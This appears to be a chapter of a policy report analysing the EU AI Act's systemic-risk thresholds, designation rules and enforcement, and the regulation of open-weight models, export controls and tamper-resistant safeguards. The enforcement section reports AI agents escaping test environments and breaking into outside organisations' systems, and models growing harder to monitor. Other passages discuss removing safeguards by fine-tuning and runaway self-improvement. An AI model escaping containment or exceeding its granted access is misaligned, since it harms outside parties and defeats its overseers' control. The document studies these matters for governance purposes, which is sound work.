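The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. That is hard to apply to a particular model, so the Commission added a compute threshold in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). According to the European Commission's summary, a model counts as general-purpose if it both took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines are not binding, but the law firm Slaughter and May expects them to guide enforcement.

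This first threshold is low. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* (2025) compares it to training a model with one billion parameters on a large amount of data. That amount is about 17 trillion tokens by the usual formula.

Evo 2, the genome model described earlier, was trained with more than twenty times the compute in the guidelines. But because it produces genetic sequences, it doesn't count as general-purpose under the guidelines, and the systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models. To designate Evo 2, the Commission would first have to argue that a model trained only on genomes shows significant generality, which would be difficult however dangerous the model became.

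### A capability test with a compute shortcut

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities". Article 3(64) and *Recital 111* of the preamble (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) define these as capabilities that match or exceed those "recorded" in the most advanced general-purpose models. *Article 51* (on the European Commission's website) presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

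The rule is therefore a hybrid. Its legal trigger is capability, judged relative to other models rather than by a specific danger such as help with biological weapons. In practice, developers will usually meet the compute trigger. The duties fall on the provider, which is broadly whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market. Neither trigger depends on the provider's revenue, so the rule applies to a start-up in the same way as to Google.

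The presumption covers many more models than a strict reading of the definition would. Epoch AI's list had 33 models above 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025, and most were clearly weaker than the best. The definition also doesn't settle whether a model qualifies if it equals the leaders at hacking but is a year behind in mathematics and biology. The main practical benefit of the presumption is that providers and the Commission can usually avoid that question by counting operations.

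CSIS concludes that the EU rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any current US state law. The state laws mostly address catastrophes, defined by large numbers of deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, while the EU rules also address large-scale manipulation, violations of rights and environmental harm. This range of harms is another reason for the test to measure general ability, since no single dangerous skill would represent all of these risks.

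### Notification, rebuttal and designation

Under *Article 52*, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the high-impact test or of learning that it will. Notice can therefore be due before training ends. A company that booked 100 days on the ten-thousand-chip cluster described earlier would know from the start that its model would cross the threshold.

The provider can argue in its notification that the model should not be classified as posing systemic risk. Article 52 allows this only "exceptionally", and the argument must rest on the model's specific characteristics. The provider must prove its case, and if the Commission finds the argument too weak, the model keeps its systemic-risk status.

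It isn't entirely clear what the provider has to show. Article 52 describes a model that meets the high-impact test but still doesn't present systemic risks. According to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines let a provider contest the presumption by pointing to the model's capabilities. The provider of a video generator on Epoch AI's list would have a reasonable case on either basis, because most of the model's compute went into producing images. The provider of a general chatbot trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^25 FLOP would have a good case based on capabilities, but would find it harder to show that the chatbot doesn't present systemic risks.

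The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those in the high-impact test. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria. The first three in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, and the amount of training compute. The rest include benchmark performance, autonomy, the tools the model can use, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact through its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex also gives biological sequences as an example of the inputs and outputs to consider, but only for models that are already general-purpose.

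The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, whose work includes classifying models, according to community.era.gv.at's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026). The panel's chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the 24-country assessment discussed earlier.

DeepSeek-V3, released by a Chinese company in December 2024, shows why the Commission might need this power. It uses about 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the usual formula puts its training compute at about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In 2025, an official quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said DeepSeek had shown that developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. The official pointed out that the AI Office, the part of the Commission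 that enforces these rules, can designate models based on what they can do.

This power can correct the main weakness of Heim and Koessler's compute filter if somebody notices a dangerous model below the threshold. But an efficient developer that trains a model with less than 10^25 FLOP and doesn't think it matches the leaders' models has no reason to notify anyone. The Commission or the panel would have to find the model and test it, or at least collect other people's test results.

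### What happens to a three-year-old capability

In the earlier example, a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. The EU rule covers this model both because it is among the most advanced and because it is far above the compute threshold. Three years later, another developer can reproduce the capability with well under 10^25 FLOP.

At that point the new developer's model no longer triggers the presumption, though the danger may be the same as before. It also fails the capability test, because the most advanced models have improved for three more years. The Commission could still try to designate it, but designation requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in the high-impact test, so the model would again be compared with the leading ones.

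The definition of systemic risk causes the same problem. The definition attached to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The Commission's guidelines, in a copy published by PPC Land (2025), likewise call such risks specific to the most advanced models. A risk that many ordinary models pose is hard to fit into either description. Toner and Fist distinguish two senses of "frontier", the current cutting edge and a set level of risk. The EU definition uses the first sense, while the fixed compute threshold behaves more like the second.

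Two arguments might keep the old capability within the rule. The first is that "recorded" refers to a level that the Commission measured at some date and never has to raise. But Article 51 requires the Commission to update its thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which fits a moving comparison better. The second argument relies on the word "impact". A model with a known dangerous skill and 50,000 business customers could qualify through its reach, whatever the leading models can do. But this argument wouldn't cover a model that a few hundred people use to design pathogens.

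Six months after the decision, a designated provider can also ask the Commission to reassess the designation if it offers new and detailed reasons. The release of much stronger models by other companies would seem to be such a reason. Article 52 doesn't give this option to a provider whose model qualified through the compute presumption, because that provider has to present its arguments with the original notification. An old model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore keep its status after a more capable model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP had lost its designation.

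The Commission could reduce the problem by lowering the compute threshold or adding benchmarks, both of which Article 51 allows. But a threshold low enough to cover the three-year-old capability would also cover many models far behind the frontier, and their providers could fairly object that they don't meet the definition in Article 3(64), which the Commission can't rewrite. A permanent rule for a specific danger, such as help with making a pathogen, would probably need new legislation.

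### Duties in each tier, and the open-source exemption

The table lists the main duties, based on the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* and the official text of *Article 53* on the Commission's website.

| Duty | Open-source model without systemic risk | Other model without systemic risk | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes | Yes |
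| Give information to companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notify the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Test the model, then assess and reduce systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Protect the model against attack and theft | No | No | Yes |

To get the open-source exemption, a provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let people use, change and redistribute the model. A company that publishes weights but forbids some uses may therefore get no exemption.

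The exemption does not apply to a model with systemic risk. A provider that previously had only to deal with copyright and summarise its training data must then meet every duty in the table. The most demanding is probably testing. Article 55 of the AI Act requires state-of-the-art evaluation, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. A small open-source group whose model was designated would have to do this, perhaps after releasing the model.

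Providers can show compliance by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while its Safety and Security chapter is only for those with systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary. In 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. A provider that follows neither the Code nor a European standard must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate.

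Small firms get some relief in how they comply. The Act requires reporting commitments in codes of practice to reflect differences in size and capacity, and its preamble calls for simplified methods for small companies. But Article 53 has no size exemption, and a start-up with a systemic-risk model still has to assess and reduce the risks. California instead uses revenue to determine which duties a developer has. The EU approach better covers a small company with a dangerous model, but it relies much more on the Commission's judgement of how much work is proportionate.

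### Companies that modify someone else's model

Many European businesses adapt existing models instead of training their own. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that a company making only a small modification should not have all of a provider's obligations. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

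If training the original model took 10^26 FLOP, the modifier can use about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP before becoming a provider. That is more than three times the amount at which the Act presumes a new model has systemic risk, and close to the 3 × 10^25 threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047. Almost nobody who alters a leading model will use close to that much compute, which is a weakness of both thresholds.

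A modifier often can't know how much compute the original model took. In that case, the guidelines set the cutoff at a third of the relevant threshold. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives this as a third of 10^23 FLOP for ordinary general-purpose models and a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for those with systemic risk. A company modifying a 10^26 FLOP model can therefore use ten times as much compute before reaching the cutoff if the original developer publishes its compute.

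Even a modifier above the limit has fairly light duties. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, the modifier's obligations cover only the modification. It would have to document what it changed and what data it used, while the original provider would remain responsible for the rest. This division is sensible when the original provider cooperates, but it works less well when a modification brings out a danger that the original provider never tested for, because both companies' work then contributed to the danger.

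Orrick also reports that the one-third figure doesn't apply to the original provider. When that company updates or fine-tunes its own model, the EU treats the result as part of the same model's life cycle, so the company can't escape the rules by renaming version 5.1 as something new. This partly answers Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint that a law on models must say where each model ends and the next begins.

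### Pressure to change the threshold

In July 2025, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*.

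The Commission can do this through a delegated act, without reopening the AI Act itself. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. This is more flexible than New York's law, under which only the legislature can change the threshold, or the federal FRONTIER Act, under which the threshold can rise but never fall.

This flexibility has not yet led to any change. The version of Article 51 consolidated on 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP, though the Commission's summary of the obligations describes it as under review. That version came after the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments agreed in 2026. The Omnibus delayed the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. It also added a ban on tools that make sexual images without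 consent. The official texts of Articles 51, 52 and 53 show no amendments.

Raising the threshold would make designation much more important. At California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, only two of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list would have triggered the presumption. The Commission would have had to judge the other 31 by capability or leave them undesignated. Yet an internal note from early 2026 gave priority to reviewing the compute threshold and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). This order is wrong because, if the Commission raises the threshold first, it will rely on criteria it hasn't yet developed.

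Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, which should eventually show how often it designates models below the compute threshold. The Commission's account of enforcement in late November, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, describes requests for information but mentions no designation of a model below 10^25 FLOP and no successful rebuttal. There is therefore no public record by which to judge the part of the EU rule that most resembles a true capability trigger.

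### Enforcement since August 2026

The model duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, and a company can be fined for refusing an information request alone. (A Reuters report carried in Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026) gives 7%, but that is the Act's maximum for prohibited practices.)

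The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Dunya News reports that more than 30 companies received them. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

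The best-known inquiries concern two sets of incidents in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission confirmed in November that it had asked both companies about every case of a model breaching containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

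Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission says publicly that it has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Lawyers quoted in October argued that this exclusion puts testing outside the Act. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 partly supports that view because it requires providers to address risks from a model's development as well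 as its sale and use.

The answer may depend on whether each model was already on the EU market. If it was, the Commission has the better argument, because the exclusion covers only what happens before that point. For an unreleased model, the companies' case is stronger, though not certain. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says a model can count as on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't extend to systemic-risk models. So a company whose European staff use an unreleased model as an everyday coding assistant may already have duties, while one that runs the same model in a test environment probably has none.

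The same uncertainty would affect the well-funded laboratory with no sales. It would pass 10^25 FLOP early in its large training run, but it might never become a provider if it used the model only for research. The EU inquiries support Ball and Ramakrishnan's case for regulating the company, because a law triggered by placing a model on the market is weakest while the model is still inside the laboratory.

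Verification is another weakness. In an open letter described by Uuk, three civil society groups and several researchers and members of the European Parliament complain that the strictest obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. Outside estimates of compute are too imprecise to replace that capacity. The Commission can demand training records, but it needs staff to examine them, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 in July, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

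### Chinese providers

The Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed to Reuters in October that Chinese AI start-ups were among the companies that had received requests for information. A provider outside the EU must normally appoint a representative inside it. Open-source providers are exempt from this requirement unless their model poses systemic risk.

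A Chinese company might try to avoid the rules by excluding the EU in its licence. Under the guidelines, however, if the original developer has clearly ruled out use in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the European market becomes the provider in its place, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. A European software firm with twenty employees could then have to document a model it did not train, and perhaps test it for systemic risks. Many such firms would presumably choose a different model.

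Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, so 3% of its turnover would be about $3 million. The Act sets the maximum fine at 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so Z.ai would risk a fine of up to €15 million, more than a tenth of its revenue. Relative to revenue, that is a much heavier penalty than 3% would be for OpenAI. But the fine would be hard to collect from a company with no European offices or assets, and a recall order would not remove the weights of GLM-5.2 from the computers of people who had already downloaded them.

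## Open-weight models under each design

Open-weight models such as GLM-5.2 are hard to recall once their weights are public, wherever the developer is based. A regulator therefore can't count on the developer to correct a mistake after release, so most of the useful duties have to apply before it.

### What publication changes

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and can watch for misuse, cut off a customer, strengthen a safeguard or withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights loses this control over every downloaded copy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that current governance frameworks are not equipped for the risks of advanced open-weight models.

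Delay in discovering a problem matters more when a model's weights are public. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got into an outside company's systems during a security test because the testing firm had set up the test wrongly. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, almost four weeks after it had opened the model to the public, and could still have changed or withdrawn the model then. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. If a similar problem were discovered four weeks after that release, Meta could not change or withdraw the copies already in circulation.

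Users can also remove a published model's safeguards, often with little skill or money. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* counts thousands of model versions on the hosting platform Hugging Face that users altered to remove every safeguard. Each may have a different author with no connection to the original developer.

Offenders already use open models to make sexual images of children. The Internet Watch Foundation has found that they prefer these models, according to *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Offenders can run them on their own devices, where nobody moderates the results.

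The same features make open models useful. According to a report by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, open models let poorer organisations take part in AI research and let users avoid sharing their data with third parties. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to the Chinese models would be a big problem for research, because scientists can modify and study open models more freely than closed ones.

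### Who holds the duty

Suppose a developer publishes a model that meets a capability threshold for biology, and 1,000 other people make derived models from it. The table shows who would have duties under each design.

| Event | Entity-based rule | Capability trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes the model | The developer, if it is large enough | The developer, whatever its size |
| Someone removes the safeguards | Usually nobody | The person who altered the model |
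| A start-up trains the model further | Usually nobody | The start-up, if the result meets the threshold |
| A business uses an altered copy | Usually nobody | Nobody, unless the law also covers deployers |

An entity-based rule gives the regulator at most one organisation to deal with, the developer. The developer can do a great deal before it releases the weights but very little afterwards. For example, it can report only the incidents it hears about, and it has no customer records to search.

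With 1,000 modifiers, a capability trigger could give the regulator 1,001 duty-holders, including the original developer. A full test for each modifier, at the $100,000 assumed in an earlier example, would cost $100 million in total and mostly repeat the first test's findings. Removing safeguards doesn't give a model new knowledge, and a good test of the original would already have measured what it could do without its refusals. The law could instead presume that a derived model has its parent's dangerous capabilities, and require a new test only from someone who adds to them.

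Duties on modifiers would work best for companies and universities that publish derived models under their own names. Someone who strips out safeguards to build a weapon won't file a report. This is a strong reason to put the main duty on the original developer, including a duty to test how the model behaves after others retrain it.

Some duties written for closed models make less sense once a model's weights are public. According to Axios, the version of a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic endorsed would have required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months. Retesting an open model could still warn defenders that newer tools had made it more dangerous, but the developer could not fix copies that others had already downloaded.

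MacCarthy reports that the US government's voluntary safety reviews apparently exclude open-weight models. Outsiders can't confirm this because the government hasn't published the framework, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists the models it covers among the unknowns. If MacCarthy is right, a company could avoid a review by publishing its model's weights, which it can't undo.

MacCarthy wants the same duties for open and closed developers. He answers critics who call safeguards on open models pointless by arguing that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. The comparison is weak, since a company that hosts its own model has some chance of noticing this and closing the user's account. But his conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison, because testing before release is worth more when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards.

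### Marginal risk, one release at a time

Supporters of open release often ask how much danger a new model adds to what people can already get. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, blocking another one protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits. This marginal-risk argument is sound for a single release, provided the new model is compared with something the attacker could really use. A closed model is a poor substitute for an open one with its safeguards removed, because the closed model refuses dangerous requests and its developer bans users who keep making them. An open model can therefore add a lot of risk even if it is less capable than the best closed models.

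The argument works less well for a series of releases. Suppose 5% of novices can complete a hazardous laboratory task with the tools now available, and each new open model raises that figure by two percentage points. A regulator that blocks only releases adding more than three points would allow every one of them, and after ten releases 25% of novices could complete the task.

A fixed baseline, like the 2021 one in OpenAI's framework, solves part of this problem. If the regulator instead allowed a total rise of ten points above the original 5%, it would block the sixth release. Blocking that model alone would prevent a rise of only two points, as its developer would point out, because the fifth is already public. Most of the benefit comes from also stopping the seventh, eighth and later models, and the regulator gets it only if it can stop them all. If a foreign developer publishes an equivalent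 a month later, the block has delayed the rise by one month. Developers in two countries could each cite the other's last release to argue that their own next one adds almost nothing.

American export law has used a version of marginal reasoning. In January 2025 the Commerce Department created a licence requirement for exporting the weights of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but excluded published models. As National Law Review explains, it also excluded any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced published one, so the threshold would rise with each larger open release. If ten successive open models each used 20% more compute than the last, starting from 10^26, the threshold would rise to about 6 × 10^26 without anyone having to decide that models of that size were safe.

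The same rule covered a model derived from an open one only if the extra training reached 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the compute behind the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. Like the EU's one-third rule, this would miss almost everyone who adapts a model.

Letting the threshold rise makes some sense, because requiring a licence for a closed model does little if foreigners can download an open one that is just as good. But training compute is a poor measure of how good a model is, for the reasons given earlier, and the rule could not stop the open releases that kept raising the threshold.

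### The dispute of July 2026

In mid-July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the leading American models. The Trump administration was soon considering restrictions on Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, though Axios pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards yet. Bessent also threatened sanctions over distillation, which he called theft.

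SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science policy director, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to train Kimi K3. It also reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, which would have barred American companies from using their models without a licence. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) doubts the accusation against Moonshot, partly because the Anthropic model, Fable 5, had been available for such a short time.

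Distillation would be a bad trigger for a safety rule, even if the accusation of distillation is correct. Such a rule would depend on how a developer made a model, so it would cover a harmless copy and miss a dangerous model that somebody trained independently.

Nvidia, which sells chips to almost everyone in the industry, organised an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The letter argued that open weights strengthen competition and let customers control their own data and avoid dependence on one supplier. PPC Land counted 77 organisations among the signatories. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Microsoft and Meta had signed. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Google signed a few days late, leaving Anthropic the only frontier laboratory to decline.

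In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would mostly protect American AI companies from competition, because legitimate American businesses are seldom the ones likely to misuse a model. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The testing requirement would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

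Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. In biology he fears the opposite, because a capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. The argument is good for pathogens but weaker for software, which defenders can patch.

Critics thought the testing proposal was effectively a ban. Masnick accused Anthropic in a headline of wanting to "ban everything that makes them good". In *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, drafted that July, Iaso (2026) described Anthropic's position as "what amounts to a ban".

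Whether the critics are right depends on what the test requires. Suppose a closed model and an open one have the same dangerous knowledge of biology. The closed model's developer could pass by showing that it blocks harmful requests and monitors its customers. The open model's developer can't monitor anyone, and a day of retraining may be enough to remove the model's refusals. If the law requires safeguards that still work against a determined user, the open model fails, so a test with identical wording for both would in effect forbid open release above that level of danger. Below that level, Amodei's proposal would not restrict open models, and the critics are wrong.

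Such a restriction is easier to defend for pathogens than for hacking. In either case, legislators should say openly that some models will be too dangerous to publish and specify the threshold in advance, instead of presenting the test as neutral between the two kinds of release. Anthropic sells only closed models and would gain commercially from a low threshold, which is another reason for someone else to set it. In its analysis of the statement, the law firm Mishcon de Reya similarly argues that regulation should focus on capability, risk and enforceable controls, not on openness alone, and warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies.

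Trade complaints about open-weight models belong in a separate law from safety rules. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that it is ordinary competition when customers leave expensive frontier models for free ones. A government that wants to punish dumping or theft can do so without calling it a safety measure.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

An open model could pass a demanding test if its safeguards lasted. One approach is to train a finished model so that later retraining doesn't restore the dangerous behaviour. Developers often report that such methods withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for comparing the methods, cites outside testing in which the best ones withstood only several hundred. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) describes how earlier researchers overturned the published results for two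 methods by repeating the attack from different random starting points or changing ordinary training settings. It extends the testing to six methods and concludes that such defences weaken as training continues. The attacker decides how long to train, so a regulator shouldn't accept a result from a single short attack.

Another approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) built such a filter for biology. It first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of warning words. The stricter version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training documents. The other version used a small language model to review some of the flagged documents and restore those it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

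The researchers then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the filter, and tested them on questions about weapons-related biology that is fairly harmless in itself. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no loss in their other abilities.

They then retrained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, in 10,000 steps. The models resisted more than ten times as much retraining as the best earlier safeguards did. Even retraining on unrelated encyclopaedia articles, which a business might do innocently, quickly undid one of the earlier methods but had no effect on the filtered models.

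These are the best results so far, but the attack was small. It used 300 million tokens, about 0.05% of the models' original training data, and took 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage many more. They think finding good training material would be harder, and note that the public dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to create.

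If this is right, filtering should work best when the material removed is hard to find elsewhere. The genome model Evo 2 fits this idea, because its safeguard is easily weakened and genetic sequences are easy to find.

The filter also failed when a user gave the model the relevant text, which an AI agent might also find with a search tool. Adding a second safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood retraining and supplied text together. Someone who already has the right documents needs the model less, so this failure may matter less than it seems. Filtering also does little to change general tendencies, such as a willingness to obey harmful requests. It would probably do little to limit hacking ability either, because much of that skill comes from ordinary programming, which nobody wants to remove.

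The tests used small models that had not been trained as assistants, and answering multiple-choice questions is quite different from doing laboratory work. Even so, filtering takes less than 1% of training compute, so a law could require it of any developer who plans to publish a highly capable general-purpose model. But filtering does not yet work well enough for the law to treat a filtered model as safe. Amodei mentions other research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in separate modules. Hedlin wants the United States to make safer open models a national priority.

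### Are open models the urgent problem?

Some people who worry a great deal about AI would leave open models alone for now. *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* (danielms, 2026) argues that the greatest danger is AI that improves itself until nobody can contain it. It argues that open models are not capable enough to start that process, and that the laboratories using them lack the computing power. It concludes that the urgent task is to stop frontier development, which doesn't require banning open weights. The author discloses working for a company that serves open-weight models, but the argument still supports aiming the strictest rules at frontier developers.

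Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* is neutral about open models and doubts they are sustainable in the long term. It expects closed models to stay about six months ahead. If the closed models turn out to be safe and the open ones dangerous, the closed models will have about six months to warn people and prepare, and will remain stronger afterwards.

Both arguments are mainly about AI taking control. They apply much less to a person using a model to spread a disease, where the attacker needs only one success and a stronger model elsewhere may not help in time. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* takes the opposing view, partly because many open models have few safeguards, and those are easy to remove.

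Events in autumn 2026 made some supporters of open models reconsider. After a wave of serious software vulnerabilities that people called "Black October", Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that AI's cyber risks had started to materialise. He also thought the heavy load on emergency security teams looked like a sign that the system was working. The wave alone can't show how much open weights matter, because closed models can find vulnerabilities too.

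A government can regulate frontier laboratories and also require a biology test before anyone publishes a highly capable model. Self-improvement may well deserve more attention than open release, but the test would divert little attention from the laboratories as long as the threshold is high enough to cover only a few releases a year.

### Foreign developers and export controls

Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 both came from Beijing, where American and European regulators cannot inspect training runs. Neither design gives those regulators much power over the models' developers. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global, with China's agreement, to be effective. He thinks limited cooperation on biological weapons is possible, since a pandemic would harm China as well.

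Export controls are one of the few tools governments already have for technology that crosses borders. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that they can still work even though developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but only at the right chokepoints. Which chokepoints are left depends largely on timing.

A government can put conditions on a developer within its jurisdiction before the developer publishes a model's weights. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreigner access to them. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), extending export controls to models in this way was unprecedented, and the order covered even Anthropic's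 foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, takes this as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while similar capabilities are available elsewhere. The episode also shows how much power a government has over closed models, because one letter took two of the world's leading models offline, which would not have been possible with an open-weight model like GLM-5.2.

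A similar order might stop an American developer from uploading new weights, since foreigners could download them, but the law on this is unsettled. Tech Policy Press points out that export controls are traditionally based on an item moving from one country to another, whereas a hosted model stays on American servers and people abroad access it remotely. Publishing weights does send the item abroad, but it may also count as speech. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends that any licensing system include free-speech protections regardless.

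Licensing would also limit who can download open models. Just Security warns that export controls on these models would end open access by forcing developers to check who their users are, and would still do little about domestic misuse. A one-time test before release would preserve open access, because anyone could download a model that passed.

Once a model's weights are published, controls on them achieve almost nothing. The 2025 licence rule therefore excluded published models. King & Spalding's summary confirms that open-weight models fell outside the rule, though WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025) cautions that whether a particular open-weight model counts as published depends on its licence. Tech Policy Press reports that the department is not currently enforcing the rule.

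The remaining options for regulating a foreign developer are indirect. Limits on chip exports can delay its next model but don't affect models it has already released, and they slow harmless models as much as dangerous ones. Putting a laboratory on the Entity List would stop law-abiding American companies from using its models, but criminals could keep using downloaded copies. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, argues more broadly that export controls can no longer determine who leads in AI.

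Hedlin would rather compete, and proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American laboratories that produce open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. The leading closed laboratories could also sell these developers the right to distil from closed models. He expects this to help diplomacy too, because China would have less reason to see a proposed standard as an attack on its industry if the same standard applied to American open models. Good open models with lasting safeguards would probably attract many businesses, but somebody looking for help with a weapon would choose whichever model had the weakest safeguards.

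MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States to comply with safety rules, which would give foreign developers with American customers a reason to submit to testing. For a developer that posts its weights online and has no American customers, he relies on the companies that store and run models, such as Hugging Face and the large cloud providers, because American law can reach them.

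## Model hosts, cloud providers and app stores as points of control

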